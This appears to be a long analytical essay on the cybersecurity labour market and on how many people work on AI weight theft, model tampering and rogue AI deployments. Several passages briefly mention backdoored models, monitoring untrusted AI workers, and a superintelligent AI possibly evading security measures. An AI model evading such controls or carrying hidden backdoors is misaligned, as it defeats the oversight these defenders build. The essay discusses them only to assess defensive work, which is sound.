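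The most direct measure is the number of suitable applicants per post, but employers rarely publish it. Raw application counts overstate it because people apply for more than one post. If 200 junior testers are looking for 100 posts and each applies to half of them, every employer receives 100 applications, though there are only two people per post. A rough substitute is to compare the number of people who hold a certificate with demand for it. ISACA's *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs* did this for various certificates and found more holders than demand only at entry level. For ethical hacking, demand still exceeded the number of holders. But many certificate holders already have jobs, some hold several certificates, and an employer that asks for one may hire someone without it.

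Employers' requirements are another clue to how tight the market is. NIST's *Preparing Tomorrow's Workforce* (2026), the slides of a March webinar, includes an estimate that dropping the demand for a bachelor's degree would enlarge the pool of entry-level candidates by 61%, so a firm that couldn't fill its junior posts would presumably drop the requirement. The share of ISACA's respondents who consider previous security experience important in a candidate did fall, from 73% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. This may mean that employers can't find experienced people or, as Information Age explains it, that they value adaptability more than they used to.

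An engineer with an offer can get better information than these surveys provide. She can ask how many people passed the technical interview the last time the firm filled the post, how long it had been open, and whether a second candidate is waiting now. If three people passed and two would still accept, her share is close to zero, whatever ISC2 reports. If nobody has passed in seven months and the budget is secure, her share is close to one for the first year.

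### Job advertisements

CyberSN counts US job postings by the kind of work they describe, using listings from a data provider and removing duplicates. Like the certification bodies, it has something to sell, in this case recruitment and workforce data, but a falling market doesn't obviously help it. In CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), the total for January to September is the lowest in the four years covered:

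| January to September | US security postings |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

The total is 26.4% lower than in 2025, but 2025 was an unusually strong year. It is about 4% lower than in 2024 and 14% lower than in 2023. The market as a whole has weakened, but these totals don't suggest a collapse.

Postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half compared with 2025, Help Net Security reports. From the second quarter to the third, they fell by 26.6% and postings for red-teamers fell by 12.4%, while AppSec postings rose by 9.9%. July is usually the busiest month for security postings, so the season may explain some of the rise in AppSec, but it can't explain the fall in penetration testing.

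These are small markets. CyberSN groups the three roles under "offense", and together they had about 10,900 postings in nine months, or 4.6% of all security postings. That share is the same as in 2023, so postings for offensive roles as a group have shrunk at about the same rate as security postings overall. About one in ten of these postings was for entry-level work. The proportion offering contract work nearly doubled in a year, from 5.2% to 9.7%, which might mean that some employers still want testing but no longer want a permanent tester.

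Job postings are an imperfect measure of hiring. One advertisement can recruit five people or nobody, and a firm may leave it online after filling the job. Postings also fall when fewer people quit, because firms have fewer leavers to replace. And postings measure only demand, so the case that penetration testing is now a loose market depends on the supply of testers not having fallen by half as well. Such a fall in a single year would be surprising, since testers have spent years learning the work and most would rather keep doing it.

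Other counts of postings look quite different. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports figures from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group that Cisco founded with nine other companies, including Google, Microsoft and the job site Indeed. The consortium found that security postings in the G7 countries were 9.5% higher in the six months to March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. Postings with a senior title rose by 65%, and those with a junior title by 5.9%.

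However, Markovic notes that senior titles made up only 6.7% of the postings and junior titles 0.7%. More than nine in ten had neither label. Employers rarely put "junior" in a title even when they want a beginner, which may be why CyberSN, using a different method, classed 9.5% of US postings as entry level. The 65% is decent evidence that employers want more experienced people, but a poor guide to how many more.

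The consortium's overall growth is harder to reconcile with CyberSN's decline. CyberSN's totals imply about 72,000 US postings in October to December 2025, down from 93,000 a year earlier, and its counts for January, February and March 2026 were also below those of the year before. The consortium found growth across the G7 over the same period. Employers in the other six countries might have made up the difference, but the two sources probably also define security jobs differently. CyberSeek counted 663,434 US postings in the year to mid-2023, while CyberSN counted 353,368 for the calendar year.

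Definitions matter even more for new roles. By CyberSN's count, postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, to about 2,400 in nine months. Yet Rob Lee, chief of research at SANS, said he had found more than 2,500 such postings active on job platforms on a single day in March. Comparing roles or years within one source is therefore safer than comparing totals from different sources. CyberSN's contrast between AppSec and penetration testing is worth taking seriously because both figures come from the same source, although the AppSec figure covers only one quarter.

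### AI that finds flaws and the people who fix them

AI is one possible explanation for this contrast. A penetration tester maps the target, searches for flaws, checks which ones an attacker could use, and writes a report. AI tools now do much of the searching and drafting. If AI cut a standard web application test from ten days of a tester's time to four, and the lower price led clients to buy twice as many tests, testers would have eight days of work for every ten they had before. Clients would have to buy two and a half times as many tests to keep the same number of testers busy.

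Software owners now receive twice as many reports. If each report also lists 50% more flaws, they have three times as many flaws to fix. Even if AI halves the time each fix takes, the total work of fixing rises by 50%. Jobs therefore move from testing to fixing if clients don't want many more tests at the lower price and AI multiplies the number of flaws to fix by more than it speeds up repair.

Some parts of repair are hard to hand over. To fix the bank's statement page, an engineer has to know who is supposed to see which record, change the check without locking out legitimate customers, and persuade the team that owns the code to release the change. A tester only has to show that the wrong person can get in. But a tester who breaks into a company through a chain of small mistakes, as CISA's red team did, also uses judgment that a scanner lacks, and that work should be harder to replace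 than routine tests of one application.

The direct evidence is mixed. ITPro describes a recent explosion in AI-powered vulnerability detection, which fits the first half of the argument. The NIST slides estimate how often generative AI automates certain security analyst tasks. The figure is 71% for assessing risks and running security tests, and zero for planning how to safeguard files. But it is 64% for a task that includes correcting errors in security files and changing access rights, so routine repair looks almost as exposed as testing.

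SANS asked employers which roles AI had affected. The most common answer was security analysts, who sort through alerts, at 32%, compared with 19% for developers and engineers who build security into software releases and 15% for red-teamers and penetration testers. SANS describes these answers as job reductions, but its chart shows changes in tasks, and only 16% of organizations said AI had led them to cut headcount. If AI were already replacing testers on a large scale, the 15% would probably be higher. However, many organizations buy tests from consultancies and employ no testers themselves, so their answers may not reflect such replacement.

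Falling budgets could also explain much of the drop in penetration-testing posts, because a client can postpone a test more easily than it can stop fixing its product. New job titles may explain some of it too. Of the organizations that told SANS they were adding AI-related roles, 23% had created or filled a post for an AI red-team specialist, and some of those specialists would have been called penetration testers two years ago. AI is probably part of the explanation, but there is no good way yet to measure how much it contributed.

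Beginners are more exposed than experienced staff, whatever the cause. A junior tester typically runs the scanners, works through standard checks and writes up the simpler findings, which is the work AI does best. Someone still has to check the results, but that takes experience a beginner lacks. In a survey of 856 security professionals who use AI at work, ISC2 (2026) found that 63% had spent more time reviewing its output over the past year, and 89% had seen its recommendations lead to wrong outcomes. In the same survey, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, while 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, and both may be true, but a job supervising AI agents is not much help to someone who has only learned to run a scanner.

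### Verdicts by role and seniority

The judgments below are for late 2026 and mainly for the US, because the counts for individual roles come from there. "Loose" means suitable candidates probably outnumber jobs.

| Role | Under 5 years' experience | 5–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Loose | Probably loose | Unclear |
| Red-teamer | Loose, with few posts | Unclear | Probably tight for the most skilled |
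| AppSec engineer | Probably loose | Slightly tight | Tight |
| AI security engineer | Unclear | Probably tight | Tight, but a very small market |

The conclusion about junior penetration testers is the best supported, because time to fill, postings and the effects of AI all point the same way. Someone entering at this level should use the bottom of the earlier range of 0 to 0.3, perhaps 0.1, unless the employer can show that it has been unable to fill the post. The evidence on experienced testers is mixed. Senior security posts in general take a long time to fill, but SANS doesn't say how many of them are in testing, and the number of advertised testing posts has halved. For an experienced tester's first year or two, roughly 0.2 to 0.6 fits this evidence better than the 0.5 to 0.8 used for senior AppSec engineers. The range is wide because almost nothing has been published specifically about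 senior testers.

The market for red-teamers has held up better than the market for penetration testers, at least in the most recent quarter. Red-teamers also vary more in ability. The people RAND interviewed in 2014 said the shortage was in the top few percent of security staff. The newer surveys don't contradict this, but they don't measure ability. A red-teamer who can stay hidden in a well-defended network for weeks may be very hard to replace even while the average tester is not.

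The case for a tight market in senior AppSec is reasonable but not overwhelming. In ISC2's survey, 28% of respondents named application security as a skills need, making it the fourth most common. Job postings have also risen recently, and AI is producing more flaws to fix. But about 31% of ISC2's respondents in hardware and software development reported security layoffs, which added candidates for open roles. The range of 0.5 to 0.8 is still defensible for the first year or two. The lower half is more likely at a large technology company, and the upper half at an employer that has the budget to hire but has searched for months.

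AI security engineering is growing fastest and probably pays a premium. But supply could catch up quickly, because much of the work builds on skills that AppSec and machine learning engineers already have. There were only about 2,400 postings in nine months, so if a thousand of these engineers retrained, the market would no longer look tight.

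## Comparing the person hired with the next candidate

When someone else would have taken a post, an engineer adds only the difference between her work and theirs. Let p be the chance that the post stays empty without her, and g the share of her output that the next candidate would not have matched. The part of her work that would be missing without her is then

p + (1 − p) × g

p describes one employer's post, whereas the added-job share is based on filled jobs across a whole field. For a senior engineer at a firm that has searched for months, p is large and g hardly matters, but for a junior tester where applicants are plentiful, p is close to zero and the result depends almost entirely on g.

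### The gap between first and second place

Suppose an employer scores ten applicants for an AppSec post, and that such scores follow a normal distribution, with about two-thirds of people within one standard deviation of the mean. On average, the best of the ten scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the second best scores 1.00 above it, a gap of 0.54. With only three applicants, the best scores 0.85 above the mean on average and the second best scores at the mean, so the gap is 0.85. The person hired from a smaller pool therefore tends to be further ahead of the next candidate.

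Interview scores predict later performance imperfectly, though. Psychologists call the correlation between scores and performance a selection method's validity, which is 0 for a useless method and 1 for a perfect one. The expected gap in performance is the gap in scores multiplied by the validity. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues) concluded that earlier summaries had put the validity of many methods 0.10 to 0.20 too high. Researchers had scaled up the results to allow for the narrow range of people who get hired. But most of the studies tested existing staff chosen by some other method, and those results needed little scaling.

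The team's follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), reports a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions. That is the highest of any single method, but down from 0.51 in the standard 1998 summary. The figures are 0.40 for job knowledge tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

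| Applicants | Gap in scores | Gap in performance, structured interview | Gap in performance, unstructured interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The gaps, all in standard deviations, are small enough that the employer often picks the wrong person. With a structured interview, the runner-up would have done the job better in about 43% of hiring rounds with ten applicants and about 39% with three. Validity also varies between settings. Sackett and colleagues estimate that in about one setting in ten, a structured interview has a validity below 0.18, no better than the average unstructured one. Combining several methods raises validity a little, to an average of 0.47 across the combinations they tried.

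The person hired should be compared with the next candidate who would have accepted the job. In a tight market, the runner-up may already have gone elsewhere. Among ten applicants, the expected gap between first and third place is 0.88 standard deviations in scores and 0.37 in performance, more than 1.5 times the gap between first and second. When an employer hires several people at once, each should be compared with the best person it rejected. If a consultancy takes eight trainees from 48 applicants, the top-ranked trainee would score about 1.3 standard deviations above the ninth-ranked applicant, but the eighth would score only 0.08 above. After allowing for the validity of the scores, the eighth and ninth would be expected to perform almost equally well.

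### How much performance varies

How much a gap of 0.23 standard deviations matters depends on how much people differ in how well they do the job. In *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, Jørgensen measured how much productivity varied among programmers who had solved the same tasks. He combined four datasets covering 21 tasks, from updates that took minutes to a small web project of about 41 hours, and counted only solutions of acceptable quality. The standard deviation of productivity averaged 55% of the mean, and the faster half of the programmers were 2.44 times as productive as the slower half.

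Part of that spread was luck, since the same person is quick on one task and slow on the next. In the two data sets where Jørgensen could separate luck from lasting differences between people, luck made up about 36% of the variance. He therefore cut the 55% by 36%, to 35%. But variance is the square of the standard deviation, so he should have cut the 55% by only 20%, which puts lasting differences at about 44% of the mean.

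With that figure, a performance gap of 0.23 standard deviations equals about 10% of an average programmer's output, and a gap of 0.36 equals about 16%. The person hired is probably somewhat better than average, so g is about 8% of her own output with ten applicants and about 14% with three.

How ability is distributed might change this. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated hiring rounds under two assumptions. When ability followed a normal distribution, the gap between the top two candidates shrank toward 0.3 standard deviations as applicants were added. When it followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people, the gap grew, because a bigger pool was more likely to contain someone far ahead of everyone else. In that case, a larger pool would make the person hired less replaceable. The result depends on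 sigma, the parameter that sets the length of the tail. At a sigma of 0.4, the gap stayed the same whatever the size of the pool.

Jørgensen's programmers are close to that dividing line. Their productivity had a long upper tail, and his estimates imply a sigma of 0.36 to 0.47. However, the gap also depends on how well the employer can tell which candidates are more productive. If interview scores have a correlation of 0.42 with the logarithm of productivity, the expected gap changes with pool size as if sigma were only 0.15 to 0.20, which is well inside the region where bigger pools shrink the gap. The rule that small pools make people less replaceable therefore probably holds for ordinary technical hiring. It could fail for an employer with much better evidence than interviews, such as years of watching the candidates work.

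Stories of programmers who are ten times better than their colleagues deserve some suspicion. The Software Engineering Institute (2020) reports that Bill Nichols, who works there, found evidence against the idea that some programmers are inherently far more productive than others. Jørgensen, who reused Nichols's data on 494 developers, does cite a company where a quarter of nearly 200 programmers completed 77% of the tasks over 12 years, but not all of them worked on the system full time.

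It is less clear how well any of this carries over to security. Tests show whether a programmer has finished a task, but a penetration tester who reports four flaws may have found all of them or a tenth of them, and the client may never learn which. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites earlier work suggesting that it can take several reviewers to find one vulnerability, which makes it hard to credit or blame any one of them. A defender's average output may also be the wrong measure, because one missed vulnerability can undo a year of good work.

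Skill probably matters more in some security tasks than in others. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), teams that had tried different techniques on a Java application associated expertise mainly with manual work, especially exploratory penetration testing, and less with automated tools. This was a single case study of the teams' opinions, but it fits the suspicion that a skilled red-teamer is harder to match than someone who runs scanners. A g of 8 to 14% seems a fair starting point for commercial AppSec, and g could plausibly be twice as high for difficult manual work.

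Employers give higher figures. In 2024, the research organization Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at a forum for leaders of effective altruism organizations. On average, getting their first choice instead of their second was worth $88,737 to them for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. Making the hire at all was worth $272,222 and $1.45 million, so the gap between candidates is about a third of the value of the hire. But the value of a hire is presumably net of salary, which inflates that fraction. Respondents may also have assumed that their favorite was the better candidate, and adjusting for this by multiplying a third by 0.42 gives 14%. Rethink Priorities warned that some respondents found these questions confusing, and none of the figures are specific to security staff.

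### What motive changes on the job

So far the two candidates have differed only in skill, but they may also differ in motivation. In most commercial AppSec jobs, caring about the outcome probably doesn't lead a safety-motivated engineer to do more good than an equally able one. The bank decides which systems matter, a ticket describes the flaw in the statement page, and a colleague reviews the fix, so both engineers will add the same permission check.

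Her motive could even be a handicap at a retailer if she spends her days wishing she were protecting model weights, since the runner-up may be happy to protect the retailer's systems. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, compared the same US procurement officers before and after changes of president. Contracts ran later and further over budget when the officer was politically out of step with the administration, apparently because such officers were less motivated to pursue its mission. A 2021 version of the paper put these officers' cost overruns at 8% above the average overrun. The effect on an engineer should be smaller, because indifference to a retailer's mission is a weaker feeling than political opposition.

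Motive matters more where an engineer decides what counts as a threat. Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' career review of information security, described talking to the security chief of a large technology company about AI startups and the harm that a leak of powerful technology could do. The chief recommended, among other things, that AI labs buy cyber insurance to protect themselves financially against a break-in. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The chief replied that nobody could sue the lab over that anyway, but then agreed. Bloomfield thought the chief was unused to considering risks beyond the company's own survival, rather than callous.

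The anecdote is weaker evidence that motivation matters than it looks. The chief was evidently competent and changed position once someone explained the problem, so the chief may have lacked information rather than motivation. A reader of Bloomfield's review raised the same objection more generally, asking whether an organization can just tell its security staff what it is worried about and how its needs differ from the norm. If so, the field needs a few people who can brief and supervise ordinary professionals, but it doesn't need motivated engineers to do most of the work.

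An experiment on code review gives this view some support. In *Less is More* (2022), developers reviewed code that contained two vulnerabilities. Of those who received no instructions about security, 3% found one of the flaws and 21% found the other, which involved the outdated MD5 algorithm. Among those told to focus on security, the figures were about 46% and 62%. One participant admitted concentrating on the code's structure and readability. A brief instruction greatly improved detection without changing what the developers cared about. Professional standards can have a similar effect over a whole career, so a good engineer can secure a system well without being concerned about what it protects.

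However, instructions only help with threats their writer had in mind, and people can misread them. Bloomfield's other example was a company with altruistic goals that hired contractors to protect its mission and clearly explained its motives and culture to them. The contractors wrote the kind of policies that reassure customers, including a warning to staff not to be "the reason [company] loses a sale", although sales were not why the company wanted better security. They had probably heard many clients claim to care about more than money. In the code-review experiment, too, many developers missed the flaws even after being told to look for security problems.

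Besides choosing different threats to work on, a safety-motivated engineer might be more persistent than the next candidate. A cap on the data that can leave a training cluster, for example, slows down researchers who have deadlines, so an engineer who keeps asking for one may lose goodwill and promotions. Someone who sees the work as only a job has good reason to stop after the first refusal, while a safety-motivated engineer might ask five times. The extra requests only help if management can be persuaded.

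The person hired and the next candidate may also pose different insider risks. RAND lists bribery among the ways to steal model weights, and someone who took the job to keep those weights safe is presumably harder to bribe. But if that person comes to think the employer is reckless, they have more reason than a contented professional to leak secrets. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions protects against both bribed and disillusioned insiders, and is more dependable than judging motives at an interview.

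A crude way to include motive in the estimate is to ask what share of a job's value depends on choices that nobody else specifies or checks. Suppose this share is 5% for the retailer's AppSec engineer and 40% for the AI developer's weight-security engineer, and that a runner-up without the motive would achieve half as much on that part. Hiring the runner-up instead would then lose 2.5% of the job's value at the retailer and 20% at the developer. Adding the skill gaps above, with ten applicants at the retailer and three at the developer, brings g to about 0.10 and 0.31.

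In the invented example near the beginning, the retailer's post had a 60% chance of staying empty and the developer's had a 20% chance. With the new values of g, the part of her work that would be missing rises only from 0.60 to 0.64 at the retailer, but from 0.20 to 0.45 at the developer. The comparison between candidates therefore matters most for posts that someone else would probably have filled. The 40% is a guess, and it should fall as the industry turns drafts like the SL5 standard into requirements an auditor can check. It also assumes the runner-up doesn't care about the mission, but many applicants for weight-security posts probably do.

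### Where the displaced candidate goes

The runner-up can take another job and displace someone else. In *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the EA Forum, a software developer takes a job at Charity A, the next-best candidate goes to Charity B, and the person Charity B would have hired goes to Charity C. Each charity ends up with a slightly better developer.

Economists have studied such sequences from the other end, as vacancy chains. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Propagation of Vacancy Chains and Their Impact on Labor Market Dynamics*, a chain begins when a growing firm creates a position and poaches someone to fill it. The firm that lost a worker poaches a replacement, and so on, until a firm hires someone who was unemployed or leaving a shrinking employer. These chains are a normal part of how people change jobs. Such replacement hiring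 made up 45% of all hiring in the paper's US data, which ran to 2016. Mercan and Schoefer (2020) report in *Jobs and Matches* that employers classed 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who had quit.

Taking a job can also prevent a chain of job moves. Suppose an engineer from outside the field accepts an AppSec post at a software firm, and the runner-up, Ana, already works at a bank. If Ana had got the post, the bank would have hired Ben from a retailer, and the retailer would have hired Chloe, who was out of work. Instead, Ana and Ben stay where they are and Chloe is still looking. The three employers may each have a slightly better engineer than they would have had, but the number of filled jobs is the same. If the skill gaps are small, so is the total benefit, and Chloe is worse off.

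If Ana was instead the one out of work, and she next takes a hospital post that had been vacant for nine months, the field gains one working engineer. The added-job share is in effect an average over the ways a chain can end, so adding the chain to a field-wide estimate based on that share would count it twice. The chain needs separate treatment only when some posts along it matter much more than others.

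If the engineer takes a commercial post, Ana, Ben and Chloe will most likely stay in commercial security, so the chain does little to reduce catastrophic risk from weight theft. Because the market for junior testers is loose, the chain will often end with someone who stays unemployed or gives up on security, in which case it doesn't even add a commercial job.

Chains are worth more within weight security. Suppose someone else would have filled a weight-security post anyway, and a year of full output there is worth 50 years at the retailer, as in the earlier example. If the runner-up is an ordinary commercial engineer, g is about 0.31, so the person hired adds 15.5 retailer-years directly, and the runner-up's return to commercial work adds at most about one more. If the runner-up shares her motives, g is only 0.14 and the direct gain falls to 7. But if this runner-up has a 30% chance of filling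 another weight-security post that would have stayed empty, that adds 0.3 × 0.86 × 50, or about 13, for a total of 20. The person hired can therefore add more overall when the runner-up shares her motives, even though she adds less in her own post.

The runner-up can find similar work elsewhere only if another suitable post has funding and an employer who would trust them. If the first employer rejected them because of a failed background check, the next one probably will too. A candidate who is the runner-up for every post may return to a commercial job permanently.

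Employers can apply the same reasoning. *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* points out that hiring someone who would do a lot of good anyway benefits the world only by the difference between the good they do in the new job and the good they would have done elsewhere. An AI developer hiring someone to run its bug bounty might have to choose between a safety-motivated engineer and an equally good one who just likes finding bugs. It should often hire the second, provided the first can get a job protecting the weights.

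## Counting the people who work on weight theft, sabotage and rogue deployment

The invented comparison between a retailer and an AI developer rested on a guess that a year of weight-security work does 50 times as much to reduce catastrophic risk as a year at the retailer. Any such figure depends partly on how many people already do the work, because the first people in a field can take the most useful projects. The size of the field therefore affects the value of a job, even though it cancels out of the added-job share. Suppose every doubling of the staff brings the same amount of progress. One more engineer then contributes 2.9% of a doubling in a field of 50 people but only 0.7% in a field of 200, so counting 50 people when there are 200 would make her contribution look about four times as large as it is.

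The only published count seems to be in Chaver's post setting out the shortlist of neglected problems. It gives a total of about 120 people, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time. The post dates from November 2025 at the earliest, because it uses the name Coefficient Giving, which Open Philanthropy adopted that month (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It was online by mid-February 2026.

### Chaver's estimate

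Chaver listed the organizations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each organization had contributed to relevant projects. The count covers people who had significantly advanced the work as it relates to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The shortlist has five problems, but the estimates treat theft and tampering separately.

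| Problem | Examples of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights and algorithms | Building SL5 systems, drafting rules that require high security | 30–40 |
| Tampering with models | Filtering training data, planning for sabotage during development | 30–50 |
| Unauthorized misuse | Checking users' identities, stopping stolen models from running at scale | 2–10 |
| Compute verification | Confirming what a data center's chips are doing | 20–30 |
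| Use of untrusted AI labor | Permissions and identities for AI workers, monitoring inside the company | 5–15 |
| Rogue deployments | Detection, response plans, secure logs | 1–5 |

The midpoints of these ranges add up to 119, so the figure of 120 is probably their rounded sum. If so, anyone who works on two problems counts twice, and Chaver says the problems share many techniques. The full-time figure implies that the average contributor spends between a third and a half of their time on this work.

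Misuse controls and compute verification mostly address dangers other than state theft, sabotage and rogue deployment. Excluding the people who work on them leaves 66 to 110 people, or perhaps 30 to 45 full-time equivalents if those remaining divide their time the same way. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them in technical work. The two counts may use different boundaries, but catastrophic-risk security seems to be a few percent of the total.

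Chaver called the investigation relatively shallow, said it had probably missed independent and unpublished research, and presented the results as a personal view. The investigation also left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, such as experiments on whether models scheme. Its count of 1 to 5 people working on rogue deployment therefore covers only security specialists, not everyone who studies the danger. METR's examination of AI agents at four companies in early 2026 probably occupied several people by itself. Chaver's employer funds this field and wants more applicants, and a low count helps it recruit.

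The requirement about existential risk keeps the numbers low. Coefficient Giving's *Key problems in AI infrastructure security*, a later guide to the same problems, says that creating and detecting backdoors in models is a popular topic of academic research, which a US intelligence research program encourages. Most of the academics working on it can't be among Chaver's 30 to 50. Outside the shortlist, Chaver gives 150 to 200 people for securing critical infrastructure, but power and water companies must employ far more security staff than that. The figures make sense only as counts of people who approach these problems with very powerful AI in mind.

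Chaver left AI red-teaming off the shortlist as relatively well resourced. Counted the same way, it appears to have about 200 contributors, nearly six times as many as weight theft. If each doubling of contributors brings equal progress, an engineer with a commercial offer in AI red-teaming would contribute about a sixth as much there as she would working on weight theft, before allowing for any difference in how much the two problems matter. Her red-teaming skills may still be useful for the work with fewer people, since Chaver says that organizations developing defenses against states need people who can attack at a state's level to test those defenses.

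### Who is in short supply

Chaver thinks the field most needs midcareer security engineers who have worked at a frontier AI company, at a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud providers) or in national security. It also lacks people who know machine learning infrastructure and hardware in depth, and people who can write standards or persuade policymakers and companies to adopt them. Entrepreneurs, academic security researchers and experts in formal verification (mathematically proving that software meets its specification) would also help. An application security engineer at a bank or retailer may have none of these backgrounds.

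These people would do different kinds of jobs. Chaver describes a sequence in which a policy research organization defines a problem, a technical organization develops a usable solution, and companies adopt it through sales, standards or regulation. Research organizations such as RAND are the most mature and can take on more staff. Security work inside the frontier companies tends to be urgent and short term. Outside the companies, the technical organizations that should follow up on a policy proposal often don't exist.

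A small group can sometimes achieve a lot. Chaver points out that the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to RAND's report on securing weights. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy publicly promoted verifying where AI chips are. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. A supporter of the field picked these two successes, so they are little evidence of what an average contributor achieves.

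A low head count can also mean that there isn't much anyone can do. Chaver lists several objections as reasonable: a truly superintelligent AI might evade any security measure, good security might cost too much, people might be too easy to persuade, and tighter security could increase other dangers, such as the concentration of power. This kind of doubt applies most to the rogue-deployment estimate. Coefficient Giving's guide cites a study by Michael Vermeer suggesting that most of the promising responses to a rogue AI would do a lot of collateral damage. But that study concerns what to do after containment has failed, and detecting a rogue deployment inside a company looks more like ordinary security work.

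On the other side, Chaver argues that security problems are better defined than most AI safety problems, and that decades of existing techniques apply to them. The work also depends less on how a particular AI system is built. These seem like good reasons to expect progress on weight theft, but they are weaker reasons to expect it on backdoors hidden in models, which ordinary security tools were not designed to find.

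No one seems to have repeated the count since. In 2026, Coefficient Giving started the *Navigators Incubator* for people who want to lead projects in this area. The program tells applicants they will belong to "a very small pool of people qualified" for such problems, but gives no number. It offers to match their salaries, up to a cap, for six months to two years while they develop a plan, ideally for a project that could grow to $10 million or more. A funder prepared to spend that much presumably thinks the field is shorter of leaders than of money.

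### Security teams at AI companies

The companies employ many more security staff than Chaver's table suggests. The only public figures on team size seem to be for Anthropic, and they are old. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was Ladish and one other person, both part time. Ladish had left by February 2024 but, writing as an outsider, put the team at a few dozen members that month, with plans to double soon.

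If "a few dozen" means about 35 and the doubling took place, Anthropic alone would have had about 70 security staff before Chaver counted 30 to 40 people working on weight theft everywhere. Both numbers can be right, because much of a company's security team handles laptops, passwords, customer data and audits, which an outside observer would not count as progress against state theft. The few who work on weight security may do it in secret, and Chaver warns that the count probably missed nonpublic work.

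The SL5 Task Force raises a similar problem. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group mentions about 50 participants. By March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues reported a technical track of 100 people and a separate track for executives. The technical track alone is more than twice as large as Chaver's whole estimate for weight theft.

But most of these participants have other jobs. They include security engineers from the AI companies, government specialists and data center staff, and the draft standard's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO. The task force's page lists a team of six, the same six who wrote the draft. If each of the 100 technical participants gave four hours a week, they would add about ten full-time equivalents to those six. Many of them would also appear in any count of the companies' security staff,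 so adding the two counts would include them twice.

The effort has kept growing. According to MATS, a research training program where Thiergart is a mentor, her team is now building prototypes of mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier AI companies. By late 2026, Chaver's figure of 30 to 40 people was probably too low for weight theft, even by Chaver's narrow standard. There is less sign of growth in security work on rogue deployment, but also much less information about it.

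### What job postings can show

The 80,000 Hours job board lists openings that its staff think have high potential for impact, and tags each with the main skills it needs. Between March 13, 2023 and March 9, 2026, it carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security. Of the 645 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, 314 (48.7%) were tagged for information security, compared with 39.2% for software engineering and 37.1% for research. About 12% of postings from the board's other employers had the security tag.

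This is good evidence that AI companies want security staff, but not that they can't find them. A company that advertises 50 security posts and fills them all within a month adds 50 postings to the board, and so does one that still has half of them open a year later. As with US security postings in general, identifying a shortage requires comparing the number of postings with the number of qualified candidates, and nobody has published the number of qualified candidates for weight security.

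The tag also covers ordinary security work. It would apply both to Anthropic's advertisement for an AppSec engineer to run design reviews and a bug bounty and to one for a specialist in protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service. About 41% of the security postings at AI companies also had a software-engineering tag, but that tag fits either job.

The 48.7% figure also doesn't describe the companies' hiring as a whole, because 80,000 Hours chooses what to list and would list a weight-security post far more readily than a sales job. And as in the wider market, not every posting leads to a hire. But if only half of the 314 postings led to one hire each, the six companies took on more than 150 security staff in three years, which is more than everyone in Chaver's count. Most of them must be doing work that Chaver left out.

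### Why companies pay for only part of the work

A company has reason to pay for security until another dollar spent saves it less than a dollar. If most of the harm from a theft falls on outsiders, the company will spend less on security than they would want. Suppose the theft of a model by a foreign intelligence service would cost the developer $3 billion and everyone else $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would reduce the chance of this theft by one percentage point a year. Each year, it would save the developer an expected $30 million and outsiders $1 billion. The developer's shareholders would reject it, although they would approve the same safeguard at $20 million a year.

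The sums are invented, but they show why companies responding to commercial demand fund the cheaper and more familiar measures first. Customers want their data kept private and the service kept running, and they can switch companies if they don't get this. They have no similar way to reward a developer for slightly reducing the chance that a stranger uses a stolen model in a biological attack. The competitive penalty Nevo described could also be large, since Ladish guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget.

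However, model weights are valuable trade secrets. Nevo's essay for the think tank IFP acknowledges that AI companies have strong incentives to protect their intellectual property, and Thiergart likewise describes theft as giving away very expensive property for free. In the example above, the safeguard would pay for itself if the developer stood to lose more than $10 billion. A leading AI company could plausibly lose that much if a competitor got hold of its best model. The incentive may also be growing, because Thiergart and colleagues expect more of models' value to come from doing research inside the company, which would make the secrets worth more to their owner.

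How much the company loses depends on who the thief is, though. A rival that sells access to a stolen model takes customers away, but an intelligence service that quietly uses it for hacking may not take any. The company therefore has more commercial reason to stop the rival than the intelligence service. Ladish expected existing incentives to be enough for SL3, and perhaps for SL4 at some companies, but not for SL5.

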